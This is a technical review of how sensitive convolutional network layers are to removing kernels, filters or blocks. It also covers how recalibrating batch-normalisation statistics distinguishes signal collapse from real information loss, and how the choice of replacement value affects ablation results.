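In a network with skip connections, removing a whole block of layers may barely affect accuracy. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted one layer at a time from a 15-layer VGG network and one block at a time from a 110-layer ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that the layers on either side of a deleted one could be connected directly. Deleting a layer this way is milder than setting all its kernels to zero, because information about the image still gets through, but deleting any single VGG layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting any one of the ResNet's 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, except for the downsampling blocks, which lower the resolution of the feature maps and whose deletion caused a modest loss of accuracy. A 200-layer ResNet trained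 on ImageNet behaved similarly, with somewhat larger losses at the downsampling blocks.

Li and colleagues did less damage to residual networks, removing filters from the first layer of each block. Most layers were robust, but layers 20, 38 and 54 in ResNet-56 and layers 36, 38 and 74 in ResNet-110 were sensitive. All of these are in the first or last block of a stage, which is a run of blocks whose maps have the same size. In both networks, trained on CIFAR-10, later stages were more sensitive than earlier ones, the reverse of what the team found for the late layers of VGG-16. For one pruned version of ResNet-56, they removed 60% of the filters in the first stage's layers, 30% in the second's and 10% in the third's, and skipped the most sensitive layers.

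Each block in ResNet-50 has a 1 by 1 layer that reduces the number of channels, a 3 by 3 layer that works on the reduced set, and a 1 by 1 layer that expands it again. Zhang and colleagues found that the 3 by 3 layer was almost always the most sensitive, leaving aside the first block of each stage. They attribute this to their method, because a factor aᵢ scales all nine weights in a 3 by 3 kernel together but only one in a 1 by 1 kernel, which makes the adjustment coarser. Width can't explain why the 3 by 3 layer is more sensitive than the expanding layer, because both have the same number of input channels. Since the result may come from the rescaling, it is poor evidence that the 3 by 3 layers contribute more to recognition.

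Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Each Layer Non-trivial in CNN?*, set all the kernels in one layer of a ResNet-34 to zero, then restored them before testing the next layer. The intact network scored 84% on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy depended mainly on the layers that change the number of channels. In a second experiment, they kept these layers and their neighbours but zeroed all the others in a single stage. Accuracy was 51% when they did this in the first stage, 61% in the second, 83% in the third and 84% in the fourth.

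The early stages matter more than the late ones in this ResNet-34, but the late stages matter more in ResNet-56, even though both networks learned the same ten classes. One likely reason is size. The standard ResNet-34 has about 21.6 million weights, 25 times as many as ResNet-56, and most of them are in the last stage. ResNet-34 has far more weights than it needs for CIFAR-10, so its last stage can go unused, while ResNet-56 has few spare weights in any stage.

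### Removing single kernels

Few scans remove individual kernels, and those that do use unusual networks. Guerra and colleagues pruned versions of ResNet-18 in which most weights take only a few values. They report that the last convolutional layer before the classifier was highly sensitive to pruning in two of these versions.

They also used an automatic search to choose how many filters to prune from each layer. It left the first seven convolutional layers untouched and removed 40% of the second-last convolutional layer but only 0.5% of the last. These percentages reflect more than sensitivity, because the search included fine-tuning and gained more by shrinking large layers. Still, in the last two stages, the search removed up to 40% from the first layer of a block but never more than about 9% from the second. Li and colleagues likewise found the second layers of ResNet-34's blocks more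 sensitive than the first. In both studies, pruning a second layer also meant pruning the shortcut.

Cugu and Akbas removed every kernel that scored below a threshold, so their results show which layers kept the most kernels rather than how sensitive each layer was to removal. In networks trained from random weights, the first layers kept a larger share than the deeper ones. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the share of surviving weights also peaked at layer 25 of ResNet-32, layer 40 of ResNet-56 and layer 80 of ResNet-110, about three-quarters of the way through each network. These peaks moved when the images changed. The first layers kept a smaller share than the deeper ones only in a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights.

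### The findings side by side

| Scan | Network and images | Removed | Most sensitive | Most tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheney and colleagues | AlexNet, ImageNet | Random weights or filters | First layer | Layers 3 to 5 |
| Li and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Smallest filters | The few layers after the first | Layers 8 to 13 |
| Leroux and colleagues | VGG-19, ImageNet | Weakest channels for each image | Fourth layer (conv2_2) | Last layer |
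| *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* | VGG-19 with batch normalisation, ImageNet | Groups of similar filters | Probably layers 11 and 15 | None singled out |
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG-16, ImageNet | Input channels, with rescaling | Later layers | Early layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Input channels, with rescaling | 3 by 3 layers, and layers pruned together with a shortcut | 1 by 1 layers with an intact shortcut |
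| Li and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Smallest filters | Layers 20, 38 and 54 | Most layers of the first stage |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-34, ImageNet | Smallest filters | First and last blocks of stages | Middle blocks |
| Veit and colleagues | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | Whole blocks | Downsampling blocks | All other blocks |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | All kernels in a layer | Layers that change the number of channels | Most other layers |
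| Guerra and colleagues | ResNet-18 with few-valued weights, ImageNet | Kernels or filters | Last convolutional layer | None singled out |

The claim that early layers matter most fits AlexNet, and it roughly fits VGG-19 if kernels are removed by Leroux and colleagues' method. It fails for the first layer of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the stages of ResNet-56 and Guerra and colleagues' last convolutional layer. It also doesn't hold for every AlexNet. *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that later layers were easier to prune in most small networks, but not in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then adapted to another task. The suggested reason is that some of its early filters were less useful for the new task than for ImageNet. The result for Cugu and Akbas' ResNet-50, which started from ImageNet weights, is consistent with this.

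*Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* (2022) reports a further exception in a network trained so that parts of each block specialise in certain classes. Removing the parts assigned to a class did much less harm in early blocks than in deep ones. This probably reflects the training more than convolutional networks in general, since early blocks detect simple features that are useful for all classes and are therefore hard to specialise in this way.

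### Narrow layers and small maps

Neither a layer's width nor how much it compresses its input seems to explain sensitivity in every network. A narrow layer might be sensitive because all the information about the image has to pass through a few channels. AlexNet seems to support this, as its first layer has 96 filters and the later ones have 256 or more. But the first two layers of VGG-16 have 64 filters each, and on CIFAR-10 the second was clearly more sensitive. Li and colleagues suggest that compression matters more than width, since the filters left in the second layer have to condense 64 incoming channels, while those in the first condense only three. Neither explanation fits ResNet-56. Its stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels, and the narrowest stage is the most tolerant. Within each stage, the layers have as many filters as incoming channels.

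To test the effect of width, the experimenters in *Input-Layer Starvation* trained an attack-detection network with 32, 64 or 128 filters in the first layer, then removed 80% of the weights in every layer. The network's score fell by 0.436 with 32 filters and by 0.191 with 128, so extra width reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Each first-layer filter has only three weights, so if removal is random, an average of about 51% of the filters (0.8³) lose all their weights, regardless of the layer's width.

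They then compared first layers with the same number of surviving weights. With 38 weights left, the 32-filter network lost 0.047 and the 128-filter network lost 0.318, even though the wider network had more filters still connected (38 against 28). If too few channels were the only problem, the wider network should not have done worse. A better explanation is that the later layers had adapted to a full set of inputs, of which the wider network was missing 70% and the narrower one 12%. Both networks were very small and did not classify photographs, so the experiment is worth repeating on an image network.

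Li and colleagues attributed the tolerance of VGG-16's late layers to their maps being too small to hold meaningful spatial patterns. The ResNets they tested on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation, since their maps never go below 8 by 8 and their late layers are not especially tolerant. However, AlexNet's tolerant layers work on 13 by 13 maps, and the last convolutional layer in Leroux and colleagues' VGG-19 works on 14 by 14 maps. Tiny maps may contribute to tolerance in VGG-16, but a layer can be tolerant without them.

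### Changes of resolution and skip connections

The most common finding in residual networks is high sensitivity near changes of resolution. Veit and colleagues found it when deleting blocks, Wang and colleagues when emptying layers, and Li and colleagues when removing filters. *PSViT* (2026) also reports it in a scan of the 90 largest layers of a spiking vision transformer, an image network whose units communicate in pulses. Most layers could lose up to 32% of their channels with an accuracy drop of at most half a percent. Beyond 64%, accuracy dropped sharply, particularly for the early downsampling layers.

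In ResNet-34, Li and colleagues scanned one layer in each of 16 blocks and listed eight as sensitive. Eight of the 16 blocks are the first or last in a stage, and seven of those were sensitive, compared with one of the other eight. Sensitivity was strongly associated with the edges of stages, but the resolution changes at only three of the eight sensitive layers (8, 16 and 28). Layer 2, at the start of the first stage, changes neither the resolution nor the number of channels.

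Li and colleagues suggest why layers in ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 are sensitive where the number of channels doubles. The shortcut fills the new channels with zeros, so only the block can supply their contents, and nothing from the shortcut dilutes the block's errors. In ResNet-34, the shortcut has its own weights at these points and fills all the channels, but the layers there are sensitive too, so the empty channels can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that setting the weights on such a shortcut to zero at the start of the second, third or fourth stage reduced their ResNet-34's accuracy to 28%, 33% or 16%, respectively. Since these networks change resolution and channel count in the same places, none of the scans can show which of the two changes matters.

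Skip connections explain well why residual networks survive damage that ruins VGG. Veit and colleagues write out a network of three blocks, f₁, f₂ and f₃, with input y₀:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

In a residual network with three blocks, information can go through or around each block, so there are 2³ = 8 routes from input to output. Deleting one block closes four of them. Veit and colleagues deleted ten blocks from a network with 54, which reduced the number of routes from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁴⁴ and left the network with an error of around 20%. They compare the routes to an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are averaged. A VGG network has only one route through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

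Counting routes does not explain why some blocks matter more than others, because every block lies on exactly half of them. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the remaining blocks refine it. On this account, deleting a refining block leaves a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which the next block can still use, while deleting the first block removes the estimate itself. This also fits Veit and colleagues' finding that swapping blocks within a stage raised the error only gradually.

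Greff and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and 5,000 ImageNet validation images to test whether the blocks in a stage only refine its estimates. If they do, the estimates should be right on average from the start of the stage and vary less towards its end. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and the spread of errors shrank from block to block, but the last stage underestimated its final values. The near-zero average is weak evidence because, as they note, batch normalisation makes a value near zero a reasonable assumption anyway.

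*DBP* (2019) attaches a simple classifier after every block of a trained network to measure how well the features there separate the classes, which can predict which blocks are expendable. In a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, removing a block that had made this classifier more accurate reduced the network's accuracy more than removing one that had made the classifier less accurate. Refinement and route counting are both compatible with this result, but only refinement gives a reason to expect it.

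Zhang and colleagues' scan of ResNet-50 accidentally tested the effect of the shortcut. In the second block of the first stage, they pruned the inputs of the first layer and left the shortcut intact. Accuracy stayed relatively high even when they had removed almost all of the inputs. In the first block of the last stage, they had to prune the shortcut's inputs along with the layer's, and accuracy dropped to zero. The intact shortcut is the obvious reason for the difference, although depth could also have contributed because the blocks are at opposite ends of the network. A flat curve from a residual network may therefore show only that information bypassed the pruned layer through the shortcut.

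### Depth, task and training

Early damage passes through more layers than late damage, so errors have more chances to grow. Cheney and colleagues argued that this can't be the only cause of the pattern in AlexNet, because sensitivity would then keep falling from each layer to the next, but it fell steeply over the first two layers and then levelled off. Accuracy near the intact value may hide small differences between the tolerant layers, so this argument limits the role of growing errors without excluding it. The residual networks are stronger evidence against growing errors as a general explanation, because damage to ResNet-56's late stages does more harm even though it passes through fewer layers.

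Scanning one layer at a time also cannot show how damage to different layers combines. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that in a small digit-recognition network, removing two units together did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. Zhang and colleagues note that pruning earlier layers changes how later ones behave, so they never pruned more than 70% of a layer's inputs, however flat its sensitivity curve was.

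Harder tasks might leave a network with fewer spare kernels. Li and colleagues explain this way why VGG-16's first layer tolerates kernel removal on CIFAR-10, where the network seems to learn fewer useful first-layer filters than on ImageNet. Cugu and Akbas' results allow a rough check, because they trained the same networks on three image datasets and removed kernels with negligible loss of accuracy. The table gives the share of weights removed when they scored each kernel by its spectral norm, which is the most the kernel can stretch a vector when treated as a matrix.

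| Images | Classes | Accuracy of ResNet-32 | Removed from ResNet-32 | Removed from ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.3% | 67% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 64.9% | 32% | 86% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 46.6% | 63% | 91% |

Going from the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 to 100 classes halves the share of ResNet-32's weights that can be removed, as expected if harder tasks need more weights. But almost as large a share can be removed on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, even though Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and is much harder for the network. In ResNet-110, the removable share is nearly the same for all three tasks. Difficulty may matter when a network is only just large enough for its task, but it doesn't predict the removable share by itself. The training method encouraged sparse weights in every case, so networks trained without it could behave differently.

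The effect of emptying a stage may depend on the kind of task as well as its difficulty. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a ResNet-34 inside a network that outlines regions in heart scans. They measured performance by the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted region matches the true one and 0 when the two don't overlap. The intact network scored 0.87. Emptying most of the first, second or third stage left the score at 0.82 or more, but emptying the last stage reduced it to 0.00. In the classifier, emptying the last stage had not reduced performance. Wang and colleagues suggest that outlining needs information about every pixel through the final stage, while a classifier may have learned enough by the third. The images and parts of the architecture also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

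Networks with the same architecture, training images and task can still differ in which layers are sensitive. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) compares fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same images and finds that the training method determines which layers are critical. It tests this by resetting layers, which is a different kind of damage from removing kernels.

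### Newer convolutional networks

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published layer-by-layer removal scan of ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design, or of any later convolutional network. *Isomorphic Pruning for Vision Models* (2024) calls the pruning of ConvNeXt "a relatively underexplored topic", and its own results are for whole networks after fine-tuning. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) measures accuracy before fine-tuning and finds that the smaller ConvNeXts keep significantly less of it than transformers do. It also prunes across the network, so it doesn't rank layers.

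The closest recent evidence comes from *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026), which removed channels from ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, all trained on CIFAR-100. A channel's overlap with others in its layer was a better guide to whether the network could lose it than how closely its activity tracked the right answer. A pilot with the small ConvNeXt-T pointed in the same direction. However, the study compared rules for choosing channels and did not measure which layers are fragile.

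The older results can't be assumed to apply to ConvNeXt, because removing a kernel has a different effect in each of the two kinds of layer in its basic block. *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) describes this block as starting with a depthwise convolution, in which each 7 by 7 kernel works on a single channel. Each filter in this layer has only one kernel, so removing a kernel removes the whole filter. Two layers of 1 by 1 kernels follow, and the first makes the block four times wider. In a block with 96 channels, the depthwise layer has 96 kernels and 4,704 weights, while the 1 by 1 layers have 73,728 kernels of one weight each. Removing 10% of the kernels therefore removes about 10 whole filters from the depthwise layer, but about 7,400 individual weights from the 1 by 1 layers.

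ConvNeXt replaces batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance separately for each image, so removing kernels cannot leave outdated stored values. Every block has a skip connection, but the downsampling layers between the four stages have none. If ConvNeXt behaves like older residual networks, its blocks should tolerate kernel removal and its downsampling layers should be sensitive to it. This would be easy to test, since trained ConvNeXts are freely available and a scan needs no training.

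## Checking whether a collapse comes from disturbed signal levels

A pruned network can drop to near-chance accuracy even though its remaining weights still hold most of what the task needs. In *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026) removed the smallest 70% of the weights from a ResNet-50 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 93.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 10.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They then re-estimated the means and variances stored in the batch-normalisation layers, without changing any weights, and accuracy rose to 88.6%.

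Most of that collapse came from a change in signal levels between layers. Restoring those levels let the network tell the photographs apart again. This kind of failure looks the same on a sensitivity curve as a real loss of information, so a steep curve needs a further check before anyone concludes that the removed kernels held something essential.

### How the signal fades

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, call this failure signal collapse and derive it in three steps. The first concerns a single output channel before normalisation. Its value x is a sum of inputs h multiplied by weights w. If the inputs vary independently of one another, the variance of x is

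Var(x) = w₁²Var(h₁) + w₂²Var(h₂) + …

No term can be negative, so removing weights can only lower the total. If a channel has 64 kernels and each contributes a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of 64 and a standard deviation of 8. Removing 48 of them leaves a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4.

Next comes batch normalisation, which still divides by the stored value of 8. The learned scale γ is also unchanged, so the loss of variance passes straight through the step:

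Var(y′)/Var(y) = Var(x′)/Var(x)

Here x′ and y′ are the values in the damaged network. In the example, the normalised signal has half its former spread, which can be enough to make ReLU output zero. With γ = 1 and β = −1, an image that puts the channel 1.5 standard deviations above its mean gives y = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in the intact network, and ReLU passes it on. In the damaged network, the same image puts the channel 6 units above the mean, so y′ = 6/8 − 1 = −0.25, which ReLU sets to zero. Dividing by the damaged network's own standard deviation of 4 would restore the value to 0.5.

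Third, the losses compound across layers. If pruning removes 10% of the variance at every layer, the share left after 25 layers is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Every image then produces nearly the same values in the last layers, and the network gives nearly every image the same label. Saikumar and Varghese observed this in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, which put over 99.4% of the test images in one class after they removed 90% of its weights. In MobileNet, a compact network trained on ImageNet, the variance stayed close to its original level when they removed 40% of the weights, but fell below a tenth of that level after layer 22 when they removed 90%.

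The algebra leaves out ReLU and the correlations between inputs to a real layer. When inputs are correlated, removing terms that cancel each other can raise the variance. The measured variances are therefore better evidence that the signal fades.

Compounding should matter less when only one layer is damaged at a time. In the same simplified model, only that layer has a factor below 1, so if it keeps 90% of its variance, 90% reaches the end of the network, regardless of the network's depth. Stale statistics can still cause a collapse if the damaged layer loses most of its variance or its means shift far, but they probably contribute less to a one-layer curve than results from pruning every layer suggest.

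Where the mismatch occurs depends on what the experimenter removes. Removing kernels makes the mean and variance outdated in the layer that contained them. Removing a filter from a network without skip connections first makes them outdated in the next layer. Humble, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning*, note that the disturbance is especially strong when most layers lose many channels.

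### What recalibration recovers

To recalibrate a damaged network, an experimenter runs training images through it, measures each channel's mean and variance before normalisation, and replaces the stored values with these. The weights, γ and β stay the same, and the images need no labels. Saikumar and Varghese used 50 batches of 128 images, about 0.5% of the ImageNet training set, and found little further gain from using more.

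Recalibration applies the same shift and rescaling to a channel for every image, so it cannot restore lost information about an image. Any difference between images that the network can use afterwards was already present in the surviving signals.

With 80% of the weights removed and no repair, ResNet-152 scored under 1% on ImageNet and ResNeXt-101, a related design, scored under 4.1%. Recalibration raised their scores to 68.2% and 78.9%. In two smaller networks, the benefit changed with the amount removed.

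| Share of weights removed | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10: before | After recalibration | MobileNet, ImageNet: before | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | – | 72.0% | – |
| 60% | 85.2% | 89.5% | 41.9% | 67.8% |
| 70% | 78.8% | 86.7% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 54.0% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 49.2% | – | – |

At 90% pruning, recalibration restored 37 of the 80 points ResNet-20 had lost. Saikumar and Varghese call signal collapse "the root cause" of the damage from pruning, but elsewhere they describe it as a cause in addition to the loss of critical weights. Their figures fit the second description better, since recalibration left more than half of the damage unrepaired in this case.

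They also removed the smallest weights first, which makes a good recovery more likely. Choosing weights by their estimated effect on the error instead of their size improved MobileNet's accuracy by at most two points, but choosing them at random did far more harm. Recalibration may therefore recover less when a scan removes kernels at random.

In *EagleEye*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) pruned MobileNet 50 times, each time choosing a random share of filters to remove from each layer and removing those with the smallest L1 norms. Most of the pruned networks scored very poorly when tested before fine-tuning, and these scores were a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. Scores measured after recalibrating the batch-normalization statistics were a better guide. Li, Wu and colleagues had suspected the statistics because the weights changed only slightly during fine-tuning. They compared whole pruned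 networks and did not rank layers, but stale statistics could also distort a ranking of 13 layers.

Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023), in *PERP*, went further than recalibration. They pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then retrained only its biases and the γ and β of its batch-normalisation steps, about 0.21% of its parameters. Like recalibration, this recovered much of the lost accuracy, though retraining everything worked better once they had removed a very large share of the weights. Retraining γ and β uses gradients to fit each channel's level to the task, so it no longer tests the network as trained, but the result again shows how much a network can recover without changes to its kernels.

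### Repairing each channel separately

Channels in the same layer can suffer very different amounts of damage. When Zhan and colleagues pruned by a single size threshold for the whole network, some channels kept most of their variance while others in the same layer lost nearly all of it. Their repair, published in May 2026, therefore works channel by channel. It first computes the factor that would restore the channel's old variance,

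g = √(v_intact / v_damaged),

and then moves that factor towards 1 when the channel has little signal left:

final factor = s × g + (1 − s), with s = v_damaged / (v_damaged + λ)

Here λ is the median variance of the damaged channels in the layer. A channel with a hundredth of the median variance has s ≈ 0.01, so the method hardly amplifies it, on the grounds that what remains is mostly noise. The method multiplies the channel's surviving weights by the final factor, adjusts the channel's constant, and recalibrates the network.

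| CIFAR-10, 90% of weights removed | Intact | No repair | Recalibration only | One factor per layer, then recalibration | One factor per channel, then recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 41.0% | 55.6% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 87.4% | 11.9% | 38.9% | 26.5% | 29.6% |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the one-factor-per-layer method to Saikumar and Varghese, whose paper describes only recalibration, with no change to the weights. They say the reversal in VGG-16 occurs because the network has no skip connections, so signals cannot get around collapsed layers.

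Incomplete recalibration is a more likely reason for the differences between methods. Ye and colleagues pointed out that batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of a filter, so if the new statistics were exact, multiplying a filter by a positive factor before recalibration would change almost nothing. The figures in the table come from recalibration on 20 batches. By default, PyTorch keeps a running average in which each new batch counts for 10%, and a reset sets the variance to 1. After 20 batches, that starting value still has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. For a channel whose true variance is 0.01, the stored variance would be about 0.13, or 13 times the true value. After 50 batches it would be 1.5 times the true value, and after 200 the error would be negligible. Consistent with this explanation, the gap between the methods narrowed as the number of batches rose from 10 to 50.

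For a layer scan, it is therefore safest to average all the calibration batches equally and leave the weights unchanged. Otherwise, a poor estimate of the new statistics may look like lost information.

### A first layer cut from 192 weights to 38

The most detailed attempt to trace a collapse to one layer is *Input-Layer Starvation*, published by Md Anas Biswas in September 2026. Its network takes 39 measurements of a stretch of internet traffic and assigns the traffic to one of 34 classes, one for harmless traffic and 33 for kinds of attack. The network is a one-dimensional convolutional network, so each kernel is a row of three weights that slides along the list of measurements. The first layer has 64 filters and 192 weights, and the second has 128 filters and 24,576 weights.

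Biswas trained five copies of a network from different starting weights, removed the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer, and fine-tuned the copies for eight passes through the training data. Macro-F1 fell from 0.542 to 0.271. This measure is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A class's F1 score is high only if the network finds most of its examples and seldom applies its label wrongly. Accuracy fell less, from 70.8% to 55.2%, and did not reveal that 17 of the 34 classes were seriously damaged. The networks also flagged 56% of harmless traffic as attacks, up from 29% before pruning.

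The total number of weights removed does not explain the collapse. The convolutional network collapsed with 5,823 weights left, while a perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, lost 0.013 with 5,145 left, and a small transformer lost 0.096 with 3,987 left. Sparing the convolutional network's first layer nearly prevented the collapse, reducing the loss to 0.013. Using a single size threshold for the whole network removed as many weights in total but happened to keep 71% of the first layer, and the loss was 0.014.

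Biswas next varied the damage to the first layer while keeping the cut to the rest of the network at 80%, and did the same to the perceptron, which had not collapsed under ordinary pruning.

| Input-layer weights left | Macro-F1 lost, convolutional network | Macro-F1 lost, perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| 998 | – | 0.006 |
| 192 | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| 154 | 0.014 | – |
| 96 | 0.055 | 0.178 |
| 38 | 0.271 | 0.323 |
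| 19 | 0.468 | – |
| 10 | 0.526 | – |

The loss grew steadily as the first layer shrank, and the perceptron also collapsed when its input layer had too few weights left. The arrangement of the surviving weights also mattered. With 96 left, the loss was 0.018 when Biswas spread them over all 64 filters and 0.212 when they filled 32 filters completely. Spreading the weights more widely did not always help, since keeping one weight in each of 38 filters did no better than keeping the 38 largest weights, which occupied about 35 filters.

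All this is good evidence that damage to the first layer caused the collapse. Biswas also found evidence against the idea that the missing weights had held information the classes depended on. Simple classifiers trained on the features just before the pruned network's final layer could still recognise every collapsed class, almost as well as those trained on the intact network's features. Retraining the final layer alone brought macro-F1 back to 0.526.

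Recalibrating the fine-tuned networks without changing any weights raised macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.502, leaving a macro-F1 loss of 0.039. The worst of the five copies rose from 0.009 to 0.519. In the copies whose first layer Biswas had left unpruned, recalibration changed the score by only 0.001, so it does not help pruned networks in general.

The fault was in the stored means of a few filters. Updating only the means recovered the whole gain, while updating only the variances recovered 0.5% of it. Updating only the first normalisation step recovered 98%. After fine-tuning, filters that had lost every weight had correct statistics and most surviving filters were nearly correct, but a few had stored means that were wrong by up to 0.77 standard deviations. This error in the means differs from the signal collapse that Saikumar and Varghese derive, which is a loss of variance. Recalibration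 repairs both, so a recovery alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

The stored means became inaccurate during fine-tuning, and Biswas did not establish why. Recalibrating a pruned network before fine-tuning did not help, with macro-F1 at 0.008 before recalibration and 0.006 after. This is the study's most relevant result for a removal scan, which does no fine-tuning. After fine-tuning and recalibration, however, the same network shape, still with only 38 first-layer weights, reached 0.502. Good recovery after recalibration therefore shows that the surviving weights were sufficient, but poor recovery does not show that they were insufficient, because the later weights may be unsuited to the altered signals.

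Recalibration repaired less of the loss in other settings, 44% to 65% in the starved perceptrons and 38% in the convolutional network on a second set of traffic data. Biswas also set pass marks before running the experiments, and the results met 38 of the 72 that had a verdict. Many of the misses concerned the size of an effect or a proposed explanation rather than the main pattern. The experiments did not test one layer at a time, since even the copies with an untouched first layer had lost 80% of the rest of the network.

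### A network with no stored statistics

Stale statistics cannot explain AlexNet's fragile first layer, since the network has no batch normalisation. Weak signals could still be part of the cause, because later layers add learned constants to their sums, and these do not shrink with the incoming signal. Zimmer and colleagues show one example of a weakened signal, the output of a first-layer AlexNet filter for a photograph of a dog on grass. The intact filter picks out the outline of the dog's back and ears. After pruning, the back still stands out, but more faintly.

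A researcher can test for this by giving each channel its old mean and spread. If a channel had mean m and standard deviation s in the intact network, and has m′ and s′ after removal, the corrected value is

x″ = m + s(x′ − m′)/s′

This does for AlexNet roughly what recalibration does for a network with batch normalisation. When s′ is close to zero, the formula amplifies noise, a risk that Zhan and colleagues tried to avoid. If accuracy recovers, the original fall came largely from disturbed signal levels. If it doesn't, the first layer's remaining filters probably don't supply the information the later layers need in a form they can use.

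### What to put in place of the missing signal

Removing a kernel or channel usually means replacing its output with zero, but zero is only one possible choice. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare four values that contain no information about the current input:

- zero;
- the component's mean over many inputs;
- the value it takes on another, randomly chosen input (resampling);
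- the constant that gives the damaged network the lowest average loss (optimal replacement).

They separate two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may combine with the other signals in ways that never occurred in training. All four methods delete the same information, so any difference between their results comes from spoofing. Spoofing can do far more damage than deletion, and corrupting as few as two weights can ruin a ResNet-50.

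Optimal replacement always gives the smallest loss of the four. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component has the constant value a for every input. A method that draws a at random, independently of the input, has an average loss equal to the average of g(a). This cannot be lower than the minimum of g(a), which is the loss under optimal replacement. If three resampled values give losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, resampling gives an average loss of 0.6, while the best constant gives 0.3 or less.

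The gaps were large in GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. Li and Janson replaced its parts one at a time while it completed sentences such as "Mary gave the apple to", after a clause that named Mary and John. For the median part, the loss under optimal replacement was 11% of the loss under zero replacement, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean replacement. The parts' order of importance also depended on the replacement method. The rank correlation with a reference method, which takes each part's value from the same sentence with different names, was 0.59 for zero replacement and 0.91 for optimal replacement.

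*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that when the experimenters cut a language model down to the parts needed for one task, they had to keep more parts if they replaced the others with zeros than if they used means. More of the network looked necessary with zeros because they are the harsher replacement.

These ratios may not carry over to convolutional networks. The parts of a language model add their outputs to a shared running total, where zero may be an unusual value. In a convolutional channel after ReLU, zero is common and means that the channel's pattern is absent. Zeroing the channel can still distort the next layer's input, because every photograph is then processed as if it lacked the pattern. In the earlier example, deleting a channel with an average output of 0.43 lowered the next layer's sum by 0.21.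 Replacing the channel with a constant 0.43 would remove its information but keep its average output unchanged.

For single kernels, mean replacement is closely related to recalibration. Let t be the kernel's contribution to an output channel and t̄ its average over images and positions. Putting t̄ in place of t gives the normalised value

(x − t + t̄ − μ)/σ

Since μ is the average of x, μ − t̄ is the average of the damaged sum x − t. Replacing the kernel's contribution with its mean is therefore the same as updating the channel's stored mean and leaving its stored variance unchanged. Full recalibration also corrects the variance, both here and in every later layer.

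Resampling keeps each channel's usual mean and variance, so it avoids the fading signal, but it inserts features from a different photograph. A layer can therefore look tolerant under mean replacement and fragile under resampling without the two results contradicting each other. Optimal replacement takes the most work. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace how language models compute their answers, starts from the mean, adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, and keeps the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. An image scan would also need held-out images, because a constant fitted to the test images would make the damage look milder than it is.

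### Recalibrate, scan again and compare the curves

The check adds a second curve to an ordinary layer scan:

1. Recalibrate the intact network and confirm that its accuracy barely changes.
2. Remove a share of one layer's kernels or filters and record the accuracy, as before.
3. Reset the stored means and variances, run shuffled training images through the damaged network, and store the plain average over all batches.
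4. Test on the same held-out images, with no weight changed.
5. Restore the weights and the original statistics before the next removal.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong, because if only the weights are restored, the next layer is tested with statistics from the previous damage. Shuffling the test data also matters. Biswas's starved networks scored about 0.51 when normalised with statistics from shuffled data, but about 0.05 when the statistics came from consecutive stretches of ordered data.

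With 6,400 calibration images per removal, the scan of 1,170 tests described earlier would process another 7.5 million images. It still needs no training.

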